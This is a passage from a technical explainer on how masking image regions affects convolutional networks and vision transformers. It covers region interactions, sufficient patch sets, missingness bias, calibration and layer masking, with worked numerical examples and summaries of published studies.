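Two masked regions can interact in this logit only through a patch that contains pixels from both. With q = 33, this requires fewer than 32 pixels between the regions. If they are farther apart, their effects add exactly, like those of pixels 1 and 5 in the five-pixel network. Within a patch, a BagNet applies ordinary nonlinear layers, so close regions can interact as much as in any other network.

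The cap reduces accuracy less than one might expect. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, BagNets ranked the right class among their top five for 87.6 per cent of images with q = 33, and for 80.5 per cent with q = 17. Long-range interactions are therefore unnecessary for classifying much of ImageNet, although other networks may still use them. As an example of what a BagNet misses, Brendel and Bethge note that five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a complete bicycle would.

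### Masking separated squares together

To find out how nearly ordinary networks behave like BagNets, Brendel and Bethge divided images into a grid of q×q squares and selected every second square in every second row. The selected squares lay q pixels apart and covered about a quarter of the image. They filled each selected square with its average colour, first one square at a time and then all of them at once. Without interactions,

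change in logit from masking all squares = sum of the changes from masking each square alone.

They measured additivity by the Pearson correlation between the two sides and repeated the test for several square sizes and networks. VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network from 2014, showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions at those distances.

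When squares interact, adding up the drops from masking each one alone counts their shared dividends more than once. In the five-pixel network, masking pixels 1, 3 and 5 one at a time lowers the output by a total of 5, but masking them together lowers it by only 3, so the sum is 2 too high.

The correlation can be high even when this excess is large, because a high correlation shows only that the sum predicts the joint change up to a constant factor and offset. If the sums on three images are 2, 4 and 6 and the joint changes are 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect, yet half of each sum is double counting.

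The design also reduces the number of masked squares as it increases the distance between them. In an image 224 pixels wide, squares of 8 pixels give 196 masked squares and 19,110 pairs that might interact. Squares of 56 pixels give four masked squares and six pairs. At 112 pixels there is only one masked square, so the two sides of the equation are the same measurement. Some of the apparent fall in interaction with distance may therefore come from having fewer squares. Thirty pixels is better treated as a rough scale for VGG-16 than as a distance at which interaction stops.

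A deletion experiment in the same paper also shows a difference between VGG-16 and the deeper networks. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 patches of 8×8 pixels that the BagNet with q = 17 scored highest, which cover about 13 per cent of the image. After masking, the average probability of the leading class was 0.151 in VGG-16, 0.263 in ResNet-50 and 0.371 in ResNet-152. They suggest that deeper networks resist small masks because they take larger spatial relationships into account. But redundancy would give the same numbers, because a network that can recognise a dog from either its head or its legs also keeps its confidence when a mask covers the head.

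The BagNet's map lowered ResNet-50's probability further than any of four attribution methods computed on ResNet-50 itself, the best of which left it at 0.379. An attribution can therefore score best in a deletion test on a network that wasn't used to compute it. Brendel and Bethge conclude that the two networks rely on similar parts of the image, which is plausible, but the result weakens the case for using the test to check how a particular network computes its output.

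### Sketches need more distant combinations than photographs

BagNets ignore how distant parts are arranged. VGG-16 also tolerates a good deal of rearrangement. When Brendel and Bethge replaced photographs with synthetic textures that kept the local features but scrambled the layout, its accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) argue that this tolerance depends on the images.

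They trained convolutional networks with receptive fields capped at sizes from 11 to 227 pixels, froze them, and trained a second network to combine their features from across the image. In a control version, the second network had only 1×1 convolutions, so it could not combine features from different positions. In another version, they shuffled the positions of the features in a fixed way before training the second network. They shuffled the features rather than the image because cutting up an image creates high-contrast edges, as masking does.

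On black-and-white sketches, adding the second network to one with a small field raised accuracy a lot. The gain was slight with 1×1 convolutions and smaller after shuffling. On animal photographs and ImageNet, the gain was modest, and shuffling removed it. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to combine distant features in a particular arrangement, and they do so more when texture is missing. This experiment measures what a network can learn when trained to combine distant features, so it doesn't show how strongly they interact in an off-the-shelf ResNet. But it means that a range measured on ImageNet, such as the 30 pixels for VGG-16, may not carry over to drawings.

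### Which components couple distant regions

The receptive-field formula gives a unit in VGG-16's last pooling layer a field of 212 pixels, compared with 30 pixels in the additivity experiment. The overlap of theoretical fields overstates interaction, partly because units respond only weakly to the edges of their fields and partly because a ReLU creates interaction only if a mask switches it on or off. A ResNet ends by averaging its last feature maps over all positions and applying one linear layer. Both steps are additive, so they create no interaction between regions even though they cover the whole image.

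Other components let regions interact at any distance. VGG-16 ends in fully connected layers with ReLUs, where every unit depends on the whole image. Any nonlinear layer after global pooling has the same effect. The softmax, which converts logits into probabilities, lets distant regions interact even in a BagNet.

Normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network, differ in whether they make regions interact. During testing, batch normalisation rescales each feature map by fixed numbers stored from training, so it keeps the contributions of different regions additive. Layer normalisation computes the mean and spread from the image being classified, so masking one region can rescale what comes from another. ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, uses layer normalisation. Most of its normalisation layers act on one position at a time,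 but the last one comes after global pooling, so it makes all regions interact.

For example, suppose two distant regions, P and Q, supply the pooled values of four feature maps. P supplies 3, −3, 0 and 0, while Q supplies 0, 0, 4 and −4. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean, here 0, and divides by the standard deviation, here √12.5, so the first value becomes 3/√12.5 = 0.849. Masking Q reduces the standard deviation to √4.5 and raises the first value to 1.414, although Q contributed nothing to it. If the first value is the logit, the second difference of P and Q is 0.849 − 1.414 − 0 + 0, or about −0.57. P and Q therefore interact even if no unit before the pooling receives input from both.

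### Counting the sets of patches that suffice

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) searched for small groups of regions that preserve the prediction when everything else is blurred, instead of masking a few regions. The paper appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024.

They divided each image into a 7×7 grid of 49 patches. A group of patches is a sufficient set if the network, shown only those patches, gives the class at least 90 per cent of its full-image probability, and no smaller group inside the set reaches that level. They looked for these sets with a beam search that kept the five most promising groups at each stage. They then removed patches from each sufficient set one at a time and counted the subsets that kept at least 80, 70, 60 or 50 per cent of the original probability.

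These counts distinguish compositional from disjunctive behaviour. In a compositional network, many patches each add some evidence, so removing a few from a sufficient set lowers the probability only gradually. In a disjunctive network, any one of several small sets is enough, but removing one patch from such a set lowers the probability sharply. Disjunctive behaviour resembles an OR between groups whose members are joined by AND.

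Jiang and colleagues ran the search on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The models they tested included vision transformers, which exchange information between patches by attention instead of convolution, and distilled transformers, which learn partly by imitating a convolutional network.

| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Subsets keeping 80% | Subsets keeping 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
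| VGG-19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 27 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 54 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training (C2) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 89 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 980 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 222 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 58 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call the ResNet-50 with newer training and the distilled transformer disjunctive because they have many small sufficient sets and few subsets that survive further removals. Swin-T and the undistilled DeiT-S are compositional. ConvNeXt-T fits neither group because it has as many small sets as the disjunctive networks and also thousands of surviving subsets. In some images, a disjunctive network was more confident with a handful of patches than with the full photograph, so masking the rest had a negative removal effect.

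Images vary a lot around these averages. Ten sets of six patches have a total of only 620 non-empty proper subsets, far fewer than the 5,360 for ConvNeXt-T. Either a minority of images with much larger sets dominates the average, or the count includes some subsets more than once. Jiang and colleagues warn that all the networks behave alike on many images and that the differences appear only over a large collection.

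### Normalisation, kernel size and blur

ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with transformer-like counts, so attention can't explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues therefore retrained it with individual parts of its design changed. Reducing its kernels to 3×3 lowered the number of subsets that keep half the probability from 5,360 to 3,090. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation as well lowered it to 673. In Swin-T, smaller attention windows similarly reduced the count from 7,268 to 4,276, and batch normalisation then reduced it to 943. In both networks, the smaller receptive field reduced the count by about 40 per cent, and the change of normalisation reduced the rest by almost 80 per cent. With group normalisation, which like layer normalisation works across feature maps, the counts stayed high, at 7,477 and 7,039. Accuracy barely changed in any of these versions.

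Their explanation is that batch normalisation treats each feature map separately, which lets a few large activations dominate the decision. Measurements in the last block of the networks agree with this. The rescaling in the example with P and Q may also contribute. When a mask removes part of the evidence, layer normalisation amplifies the rest, so the network's confidence can stay high. Layer normalisation could therefore couple distant regions and still make the probability fall gently.

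Normalisation is not the only influence on the count. Distillation reduced it for DeiT-S from 2,408 to 468, although the network kept its layer normalisation. The paper also describes batch normalisation as leading to disjunctive behaviour, with more sets and fewer patches in each, but the retrained ConvNeXts only partly support this. Batch normalisation made the sets more fragile, but with 3×3 kernels the network had 9.3 sufficient sets under either normalisation, with 6.6 patches each under layer normalisation and 6.5 under batch normalisation.

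The choice of baseline has as large an effect as normalisation. Jiang and colleagues repeated the search with plain grey instead of blur. ConvNeXt-T's count of surviving subsets fell from 5,360 to 769 and Swin-T's from 7,268 to 1,374, while ResNet-50's fell only from 297 to 234. ConvNeXt-T therefore had 18 times as many surviving subsets as ResNet-50 with blur, but only about three times as many with grey. Swin-T's sufficient sets needed more patches than ResNet-50's with blur, but fewer with grey. Blur leaves the coarse colours and shapes of the hidden patches in the picture, so part of the difference may be that ConvNeXt and Swin are better at using what remains. The architectures still differ with grey, but the size of the difference depends largely on the baseline.

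### Masking one of several sufficient parts

Disjunctive behaviour is a serious problem for tests that mask one region. Suppose a network outputs 1 if all six patches of a dog's head or all six patches of its legs are visible, and 0 otherwise. If both are visible, masking any one patch, or even the entire head, leaves the output at 1. The removal effect of the dog's nose is therefore 0, the same as for a patch of bare wall, so an attribution that correctly gives the nose a positive score and the wall a score of 0 would look wrong about the nose.

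A deletion test eventually shows that the twelve patches matter, but its score depends heavily on the order in which they are removed. That order is arbitrary, because by symmetry all twelve patches have the same Shapley value, 1/12. If all the head patches are removed first, the output stays at 1 for six steps and drops at the seventh. If head and leg patches alternate, it drops at the second. Alternating therefore scores better on the deletion test, but restoring the head first scores better on the insertion test, because it brings the output to 1 after six steps instead of eleven.

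The softmax can make regions look redundant in the probability even when they do not interact. Suppose that, in a choice between two classes, the logit starts at −2 and each of three patches adds 5. With one patch visible, the logit is 3 and the probability is 0.95, so each patch is a sufficient set by the 90 per cent rule. With all three visible, the logit is 13. Masking one patch reduces the logit to 8, but the probability stays above 0.999. The network would count as disjunctive even though it is additive until the softmax. Because Jiang and colleagues measured probabilities, their counts include both this kind of saturation and genuine alternatives inside the network. Tracking the logit in a deletion test would resolve the saturated case, but it would not help with the head and the legs if the OR lies in the network's earlier layers.

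### Newer networks, measured in 2025

The 30-pixel figure comes from a 2019 experiment on a network that was already old. Three 2025 papers examine newer networks, but none repeats the comparison between joint and summed changes.

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object to how Jiang and colleagues define sufficiency. If a network gives the right class a low probability on the full image, a subset that keeps 90 per cent of that probability may not make it the leading class. The objection applies more strongly to the subsets that Jiang and colleagues counted at thresholds as low as 50 per cent. Kelly and colleagues instead require that the leading class stay the same. Their program covers parts of the image in many combinations, ranks the pixels by how often they belong to combinations that preserve the class, and adds pixels in that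 order until the network predicts the class again. The resulting set is close to minimal but not guaranteed to be the smallest.

Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the average sufficient set covered 5 to 8 per cent of the image in three ConvNeXt-V2 networks and 5 to 7 per cent in three EVA networks, which are large vision transformers. It covered 13 to 14 per cent in ResNet-152 and 23 to 25 per cent in the older Inception networks. So a modern network can often keep its answer with more than nine tenths of the photograph missing. Masking only the sufficient set might not change the answer, though, because an image can have more than one. Kelly and colleagues found several in a picture of a peacock. They also note that nearly all their masked images are out of distribution, so a small set may show that a network tolerates the mask well rather than that it uses little of the intact photograph.

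*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that does not depend on how well a network tolerates masking. Each pair of pictures uses the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network passes only if it recognises both. Among the 86 networks tested, BagNets stayed near chance. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs passed 24 per cent of the pairs. SigLIP, a transformer with similar ImageNet accuracy that was trained on images paired with text, passed 78 per cent.

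A network can pass without interactions, because an additive network could score the same piece differently in each position. For example, it could count a trunk-like piece as "elephant" only on the left. Doshi and colleagues therefore also restricted attention in DINOv2, a transformer that learned from unlabelled images and passed 61 per cent. Performance collapsed, most of all in the middle layers, when each patch could attend only to others within one or two patches, but hardly changed when it could attend only to patches farther away. Restricting attention to nearby patches did less damage in the transformer trained on labels. DINOv2 evidently combines distant regions more than the label-trained transformer does, even though their architectures are similar, so the reach of interactions depends on training as well as on the layers.

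*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) measured second differences directly, using the log-odds of the correct class. For each pair of regions, it averaged the second difference over all contexts with the same number of other regions visible. In both convolutional networks and vision transformers, the averages were large when almost none or almost all of the other regions were visible, and small in between. In the five-pixel network, by contrast, the average for pixels 2 and 3 rises steadily from 0 with no other pixel visible to 2/3, 4/3 and 2 with one, two and three visible.

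They attribute the dip to the number of contexts. With 49 patches, a pair has 47 contexts in which one other patch is visible and about 16 trillion in which 23 others are. During training, the signals from so many contexts conflict, which makes a consistent interaction hard to learn.

A deletion test spends most of its steps in the middle range, where these averages are small. Individual interactions there can still be large, because Deng and colleagues average over contexts before they take the size of the result. A pair with a second difference of +1 in half of the contexts and −1 in the other half gets an average of 0, but a deletion test passes through only one context at each step, so nothing cancels. The shortcut of measuring a pair only in the intact and the nearly empty image probably exaggerates how much a typical pair interacts, because average interactions in trained networks are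 strongest in those two contexts.

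## Masked photographs in a ResNet and in a vision transformer

A network's output on a half-masked photograph also depends on what the mask looks like. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this effect, which they call missingness bias, in ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a small vision transformer that can process a photograph with some of its patches left out. The two networks are similar in size, with 26 million parameters in ResNet-50 and 22 million in ViT-S.

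### Removing patches in three orders

They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, cut each into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, and removed the patches one after another. For ResNet-50 they painted the removed patches black, while ViT-S received only the remaining patches. They removed patches in three different orders: random, most salient first, and least salient first. They computed saliency, a rough guide to relevance, from a standard ResNet-50 and used the same saliency ranking for both networks.

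ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly in all three removal orders, though not equally quickly. If masking only removed information, they should have stayed the same for some time when the least salient patches were removed first. ViT-S's predictions mostly stayed the same even when large parts of the photograph were removed.

Jain and colleagues also measured how closely the new answers were related to the old ones. They used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, so that two breeds of dog are close together and a dog and a crossword are far apart. By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's changed answers were largely unrelated to the photograph, while ViT-S's were still related to it.

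With half of the patches removed at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black, while ViT-S classified it as a flatworm or a sea slug. The crossword predictions are the best evidence in the study for a mask artefact, because black squares scattered over a grid look like a crossword. The changed predictions alone could have come from losing many weakly relevant patches at once, or from interactions, since a patch with low saliency can still belong to a set with a large dividend. But neither explains well why so many different photographs were classified as crosswords.

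The bias was much the same when Jain and colleagues filled the patches with the average colour of the dataset, one random colour per image, or a random colour per pixel. Blur reduced it but didn't remove it. They also found the bias in VGG-16, in an Inception network and in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples.

Very large patches produced less bias, probably in part because they create less new edge. Blacking out 98 random patches, half of the 14×14 grid, creates about 183 borders between black and visible patches, which add up to about 2,900 pixels of new edge. Blacking out half the image at random in patches of 56×56 pixels creates only about 720 pixels.

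### What a convolution computes at a masked place

Take a first-layer kernel with three weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃, and a constant b, moving along a row of pixels. Where all three pixels are visible, the unit computes

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b.

Well inside a mask with fill value m, it computes

(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)m + b.

Filling the masked region with 0 still leaves the constant b, which a ReLU passes on if it is positive. Another fill might bring this unit to zero, but the other kernels in the layer have different weights and would need different fills. Even a zero output would not mark the region as missing, because the next layer multiplies it by its own weights and adds its own constant, exactly as it would if the region were visible and lacked the feature.

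At the mask's border, the kernel covers both original and masked pixels and computes w₁x₁ + (w₂ + w₃)m + b. A jump in brightness there can activate edge units, as in the strip of four equal pixels. The region where original and masked pixels mix then widens with each layer, and ResNet-50's final average over 49 positions includes the positions under the mask.

Skipping the masked positions in one layer wouldn't solve the problem, because the next layer needs a complete grid. Some methods carry the mask through all the layers. With one of them, described in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ResNet-50 stayed above 70 per cent accuracy with up to half of the image's patches removed. The crossword errors are therefore avoidable in a convolutional network.

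### What a transformer drops

Before a vision transformer combines patches, it turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that depends only on the pixels in that patch, and adds a code for the patch's position. So at this stage no token straddles the edge of a mask.

From then on, the network processes the tokens as a set. In an attention layer, each token i collects a weighted average of the values v of all tokens:

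collected value = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

The score sᵢⱼ determines how much token j contributes to token i. Both sums work with any number of tokens. To remove a patch, Jain and colleagues delete its token before the first attention layer, so its term disappears from both sums. The remaining tokens keep their position codes. If a region doesn't follow the grid, they delete every token it touches, which removes slightly more than the region.

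The comparison between ResNet-50 and ViT-S changes both the network and the method of removing patches, so Jain and colleagues also ran ViT-S with black patches. Even then, it showed clearly less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. Part of the difference between the two networks therefore comes from the transformer's greater tolerance of black patches.

### A control for artefacts but not for interaction

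Dropping a token removes the black square and its edges, but it doesn't isolate the patch's own contribution. Removing a dog's ear also removes every dividend the ear shares with the cheek or any other region, whether the model uses convolution or attention.

Attention also creates interactions because its weights must add up to 1. Suppose one attention step gives equal weight to the ear, the cheek and a patch of wall, and their values for "dog" are 3, 3 and 0. The output is 2. It rises to 3 without the wall, falls to 1.5 without the ear, and is 3 without both. The wall has a removal effect of −1 although its own value is 0, and the second difference of ear and wall is 2 − 1.5 − 3 + 3 = 0.5. With 196 tokens, dropping one will usually change the weights much less than this, but a deletion test eventually drops most of the tokens.

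Dropping tokens is still a useful control within one transformer. Suppose a black square over the ear lowers the logit by 5, while dropping the ear's token lowers it by 3. The difference of 2 estimates the effect of the square, and the remaining 3 combine the ear's own contribution with its interactions. This estimate is rough because a reduced set of tokens is also unfamiliar to a transformer that normally receives all 196, and the shape of the gap can still be inferred from the position codes of the remaining tokens. The 2 points can't be subtracted from a result for ResNet-50, which may respond to the square quite differently.

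In another experiment, Jain and colleagues took 21,634 photographs with people in them from MS-COCO, a collection with boxes drawn around 80 kinds of object, and removed the people. They then compared the other objects each network detected before and after. The transformer's list changed less, which they count in its favour. But a network may use a person as evidence for a tennis racket, and then its confidence in the racket should fall when the person disappears. The smaller change could mean either that the removal causes a weaker artefact in the transformer or that the transformer relies less on people to recognise other objects.

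### Explanations computed from masked images

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) switches off random groups of regions, runs the network on each version, and fits a linear formula that predicts the class score from which regions are on. Each region's weight in the formula is its attribution.

LIME switches regions off at random, so many of its images are heavily masked, and ResNet-50 tends to classify these as "crossword puzzle". Jain and colleagues ran LIME on 1,000 versions of each photograph with each of eight fill colours, then compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random rankings would. For ViT-S, they agreed perfectly because masked patches were dropped rather than filled with a colour, so the agreement is not evidence of their quality.

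Jain and colleagues also ran a more informative deletion test, in which they removed the patches that each of four explanations ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. One explanation came from the tested network, one from a copy trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture, and one was random. On ResNet-50, all four changed the prediction at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish an explanation of the network from a random one. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation changed predictions fastest and the copy's came second, while the ResNet's explanation and the random one changed few predictions. The test also worked on a ResNet-50 that they had trained on photographs with half the patches blacked out.

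LIME's formula has no terms for pairs or larger groups, so interactions end up in the weights of single regions. In the five-pixel network with the ReLU, if every pixel is on half of the time and all versions count equally, the weights approach 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Each triple adds 1/4 to the weight of each of its pixels, because the other two are both on in a quarter of the versions. Pixel 3 is in all three triples, so it gets 3/4, although masking it lowers the output by 3. LIME mixes interactions into its weights in the same way on a transformer, even if the network drops its tokens cleanly.

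### Correcting the logits afterwards

If masks shift a network's outputs in a regular way, it may be enough to shift the outputs back. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, do this with a method called MCal, which leaves the network as it is. MCal replaces the logits z of a masked image with

Wz + b,

where W is a matrix with a row and a column for each class, and b has one constant per class. They fit W and b on pairs consisting of an intact image and a masked version of it. The fit pushes the corrected output for the masked version towards the class that the network predicted for the intact image. The objective is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Because the bias depends on how much of the image is masked, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate W and b for each of several masking rates. For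 images, they used 16 rates from 0 to 15/16.

Missingness bias here is the KL divergence between how often the network predicts each class on masked images and on intact ones, so it is 0 if the frequencies match. On chest X-rays with black patches, a vision transformer had a bias of 0.170. Filling the patches with the average pixel value reduced this to 0.097, retraining on masked images to 0.027, and MCal to 0.009. Retraining did better on brain scans, where it reached 0.0007. MCal also needs a separate fit for each masking rate to work well, since a single correction for all rates usually did worse than retraining.

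On the X-rays, Sridhar and colleagues also tried suppressing the masked patches inside the attention layers, as Jain and colleagues recommend. This lowered the bias only from 0.170 to 0.150. If black squares caused most of the shift, removing them from the computation should have lowered the bias more. Some of the shift may come from lost evidence, because a network that looks for signs of disease should predict "healthy" more often when masks cover those signs, and this is counted as bias. But lost evidence can't easily explain the whole shift. On brain scans, the shift towards "healthy" persisted even when Sridhar and colleagues avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

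The measure can also miss errors, because it compares only how often each class is predicted. If masking turned ten "tumour" predictions into "healthy" and ten "healthy" predictions into "tumour", the bias would be 0. Sridhar and colleagues call the bias "superficial", and their result supports this for the overall distribution of predictions. It doesn't show that a linear correction recovers what the network would have computed from each masked image without the artefact.

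MCal can't separate a region's own contribution from its interactions. If the same W and b apply to every version of an image, b cancels from all removal effects and second differences. W combines the dividends of the different classes in the same proportions for every set of regions. For example, if W halves the logit of the five-pixel network, each triple has a dividend of 1/2, and pixel 3 has a removal effect of 1.5, which is still the sum of three triples' dividends. W acts only on the logits, which don't identify the missing region.

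Because MCal fits each masking rate separately, it can remove some artefacts that look like interactions. Suppose an image has 16 regions and a logit of 4, and two of the regions contribute 2 each without interacting. Besides removing these contributions, the mask lowers the logit by a further 1 if it covers one of the two regions and by a further 3 if it covers both. The outputs with neither, the first, the second and both masked are then 4, 1, 1 and −3, which give a second difference of −1. If the correction adds 1 for one masked region and 3 for two, the outputs become 4, 2, 2 and 0, and the second difference is 0.

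But two regions that really interacted in this way would produce the same four outputs, and the correction would erase their interaction. The correction depends only on the number of masked regions, so it also can't adjust for an artefact that is strong on bare wall and weak on fur. It may not help with small masks either. In a photograph with 196 patches, the nearest fitted rate for one or two masked patches is 0, the same as for the intact image, so b cancels again.

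Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal improves explanations from LIME and from SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values. On brain scans, the corrected network lost less confidence when only the top-ranked patches remained. However, they had trained the correction to restore the network's original answer on masked images, which should improve the result for a poor ranking too. The corrected network also lost less confidence when they removed the top-ranked patches. They describe this as robustness, but a deletion test would count it against the explanation. A network that ignored masks would do well on both measures, even though removing any region would have no effect on its output.

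### Four kinds of mask on breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven explanation methods on a single transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They compared three fills with attention masking, which excludes the selected patches from the attention computation. The black and white fills were ten standard deviations below and above the average intensity, outside the range of the test scans. The third fill was the darkest value in each scan.

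In deletion tests, where a lower score is better, the two best methods were Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout. Grad-CAM combines internal features according to how sensitive the class score is to each. Gradient Attention Rollout follows attention through the layers and weights it by similar sensitivities.

| Mask | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | Random minus best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
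| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.009 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Darkest value in scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

With black patches, removing patches at random reduced confidence almost as fast as removing those that the best methods ranked highest. Another method, HiResCAM, scored 0.358, slightly worse than random. With attention masking, random removal scored 0.512, while all the gradient-based methods tested scored between 0.336 and 0.417. The two best methods scored almost the same with both kinds of masking, so the gap between them and random removal widened because random removal reduced confidence much less without black patches.

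The order of the two best methods also changes with the mask, but this is weak evidence because their scores differ by at most 0.010 and their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap for every mask. Poolpol and colleagues also give two scores for a third method, GMAR, in what appears to be the same test with attention masking. Those scores, 0.412 and 0.445, differ by more than three times the largest gap between the two best methods.

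Filling removed pixels with the darkest value in the scan gave nearly as wide a gap from random removal as attention masking did. An extreme fill therefore seems to have caused much of the trouble, and a fill within the normal range avoided most of it. The study covers only 116 test scans and a network with 57 per cent accuracy, so the ranking of methods may not hold for other scans or networks. A wide gap from random removal also does not show that a test has resolved interactions, because the 24 tied rankings of the five-pixel network beat random removal too.

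### A high score from a different computation

Insertion and deletion curves record only the output, so two images can get the same score through different hidden computations. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. To induce it, they built an attribution method that directly optimises the insertion test. At each of five masking levels, the method searches for the mask that gives the class the highest logit, while keeping each smaller visible area inside the next larger one. The attribution is the average of the five masks.

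On ResNet-50, this method reached an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best established method tested. Its deletion score of 0.207 was the worst in the comparison, and its maps consisted of scattered fragments.

Zhang and McMillan tested whether the network relied on the same features in the masked images as in the intact photograph by setting channels (whole feature maps) in a late layer to zero. Using the intact image, they zeroed one channel at a time, always the one whose loss lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels still at zero. Most established methods kept 38 to 46 per cent of their insertion score, while the optimised maps kept 82 per cent. In a control on VGG-16, zeroing the same number of random channels left the scores almost unchanged. The optimised maps evidently got most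 of their score from features that mattered less on the intact photograph.

A mask can create evidence for a class even on an entirely black image. Zhang and McMillan optimised masks on such an image towards each of 999 classes, blending the black with a different fill value. ResNet-50 predicted the requested class in 97.1 per cent of the trials. The black image contained nothing to explain, so the pattern of the mask must have supplied the evidence. The random squares that ResNet-50 classified as a crossword were not optimised, but that error also came from the pattern of the mask.

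They reduced the problem by blocking any search step that would move a hidden value farther from its value on the intact image. ResNet-50's insertion score then fell to 0.590, still above those of the established methods. The share that survived the loss of the channels fell to 42 per cent, and the success rate on the black image fell to 0.1 per cent.

Transformers have this problem too. On DeiT-Small, the optimised masks produced the requested class from a black image in 99.5 per cent of trials. These masks blended pixel values rather than dropping tokens, so the result applies only to filled images. Zhang and McMillan also replaced the channel test with one that masks the patches most important to the original prediction. This test didn't distinguish the optimised maps, which kept 45 per cent of their score, from two established methods, which kept 46 and 47 per cent.

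Any masking test changes the hidden computation to some extent, even without an artefact, so Zhang and McMillan use their measures to rank attributions and set no threshold for an acceptable change. The channel test is also a masking test, applied inside the network with zero as its baseline. It zeroes channels one at a time, so it can miss two channels if either alone is enough to support the prediction.

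## Carrying the mask through the layers

A convolution can't drop a masked patch as a vision transformer can, but a program can record which positions are missing and reapply that record at every layer. Sriram Balasubramanian and Soheil Feizi do this in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2023. Their method, layer masking, works on a trained network without changing its weights.

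### The algorithm

Each layer receives its usual feature maps and a mask, which is a grid with 1 for every visible position and 0 for every masked one. For a convolution or pooling layer with kernel size k, the method takes four steps:

1. Set the values at all masked positions to zero.
2. Fill the masked positions along the border with the average of their visible neighbours. Treat these as visible, fill the next strip in the same way, and continue for k rounds.
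3. Apply the layer as usual.
4. Update the mask by max pooling with the layer's own kernel size and stride, so that a new position counts as visible if the kernel touched at least one visible value.

Balasubramanian and Feizi call the second step neighbour padding. After k rounds, no kernel that covers a visible position also covers an unfilled one.

ReLU and batch normalisation act on single values, so they need no padding and leave the mask unchanged. A ResNet also has shortcuts, which add a block's input to its output. At these sums, layer masking keeps only positions visible in both. The global average near the end covers only visible positions, so the features of a half-masked photograph don't shrink to half their size.

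The fourth step keeps the units that straddle the border of the mask. Discarding them would shrink the visible area at every layer until little remained. But these units depend on whatever fills the masked cells, and filling those cells with zeros would create an artificial edge, so the method needs the padding.

### One row of pixels

Take a row of nine pixels with a bright bar in the middle: 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9, 5, 5, 5. The units respond where brightness rises from left to right,

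uᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁),

and the output is the sum of units 2 to 8. Now mask the bar, first with ordinary zeros and then with layer masking.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact pixels | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | |
| Units | – | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 8 |
| Bar set to zero | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | |
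| Units | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | – | 10 |
| Bar after neighbour padding | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | |
| Units | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | off | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

With zeros, the output rises from 8 to 10 because the black gap has a rising edge on its right, so the bar's removal effect is −2. With layer masking, the first round of padding fills positions 4 and 6 with the value 5, and the second does the same for position 5. No edge is left, so the output falls to 0 and the removal effect is 8.

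Unit 5 is off because its three inputs are all masked, so it would not pass on a constant if it had one.

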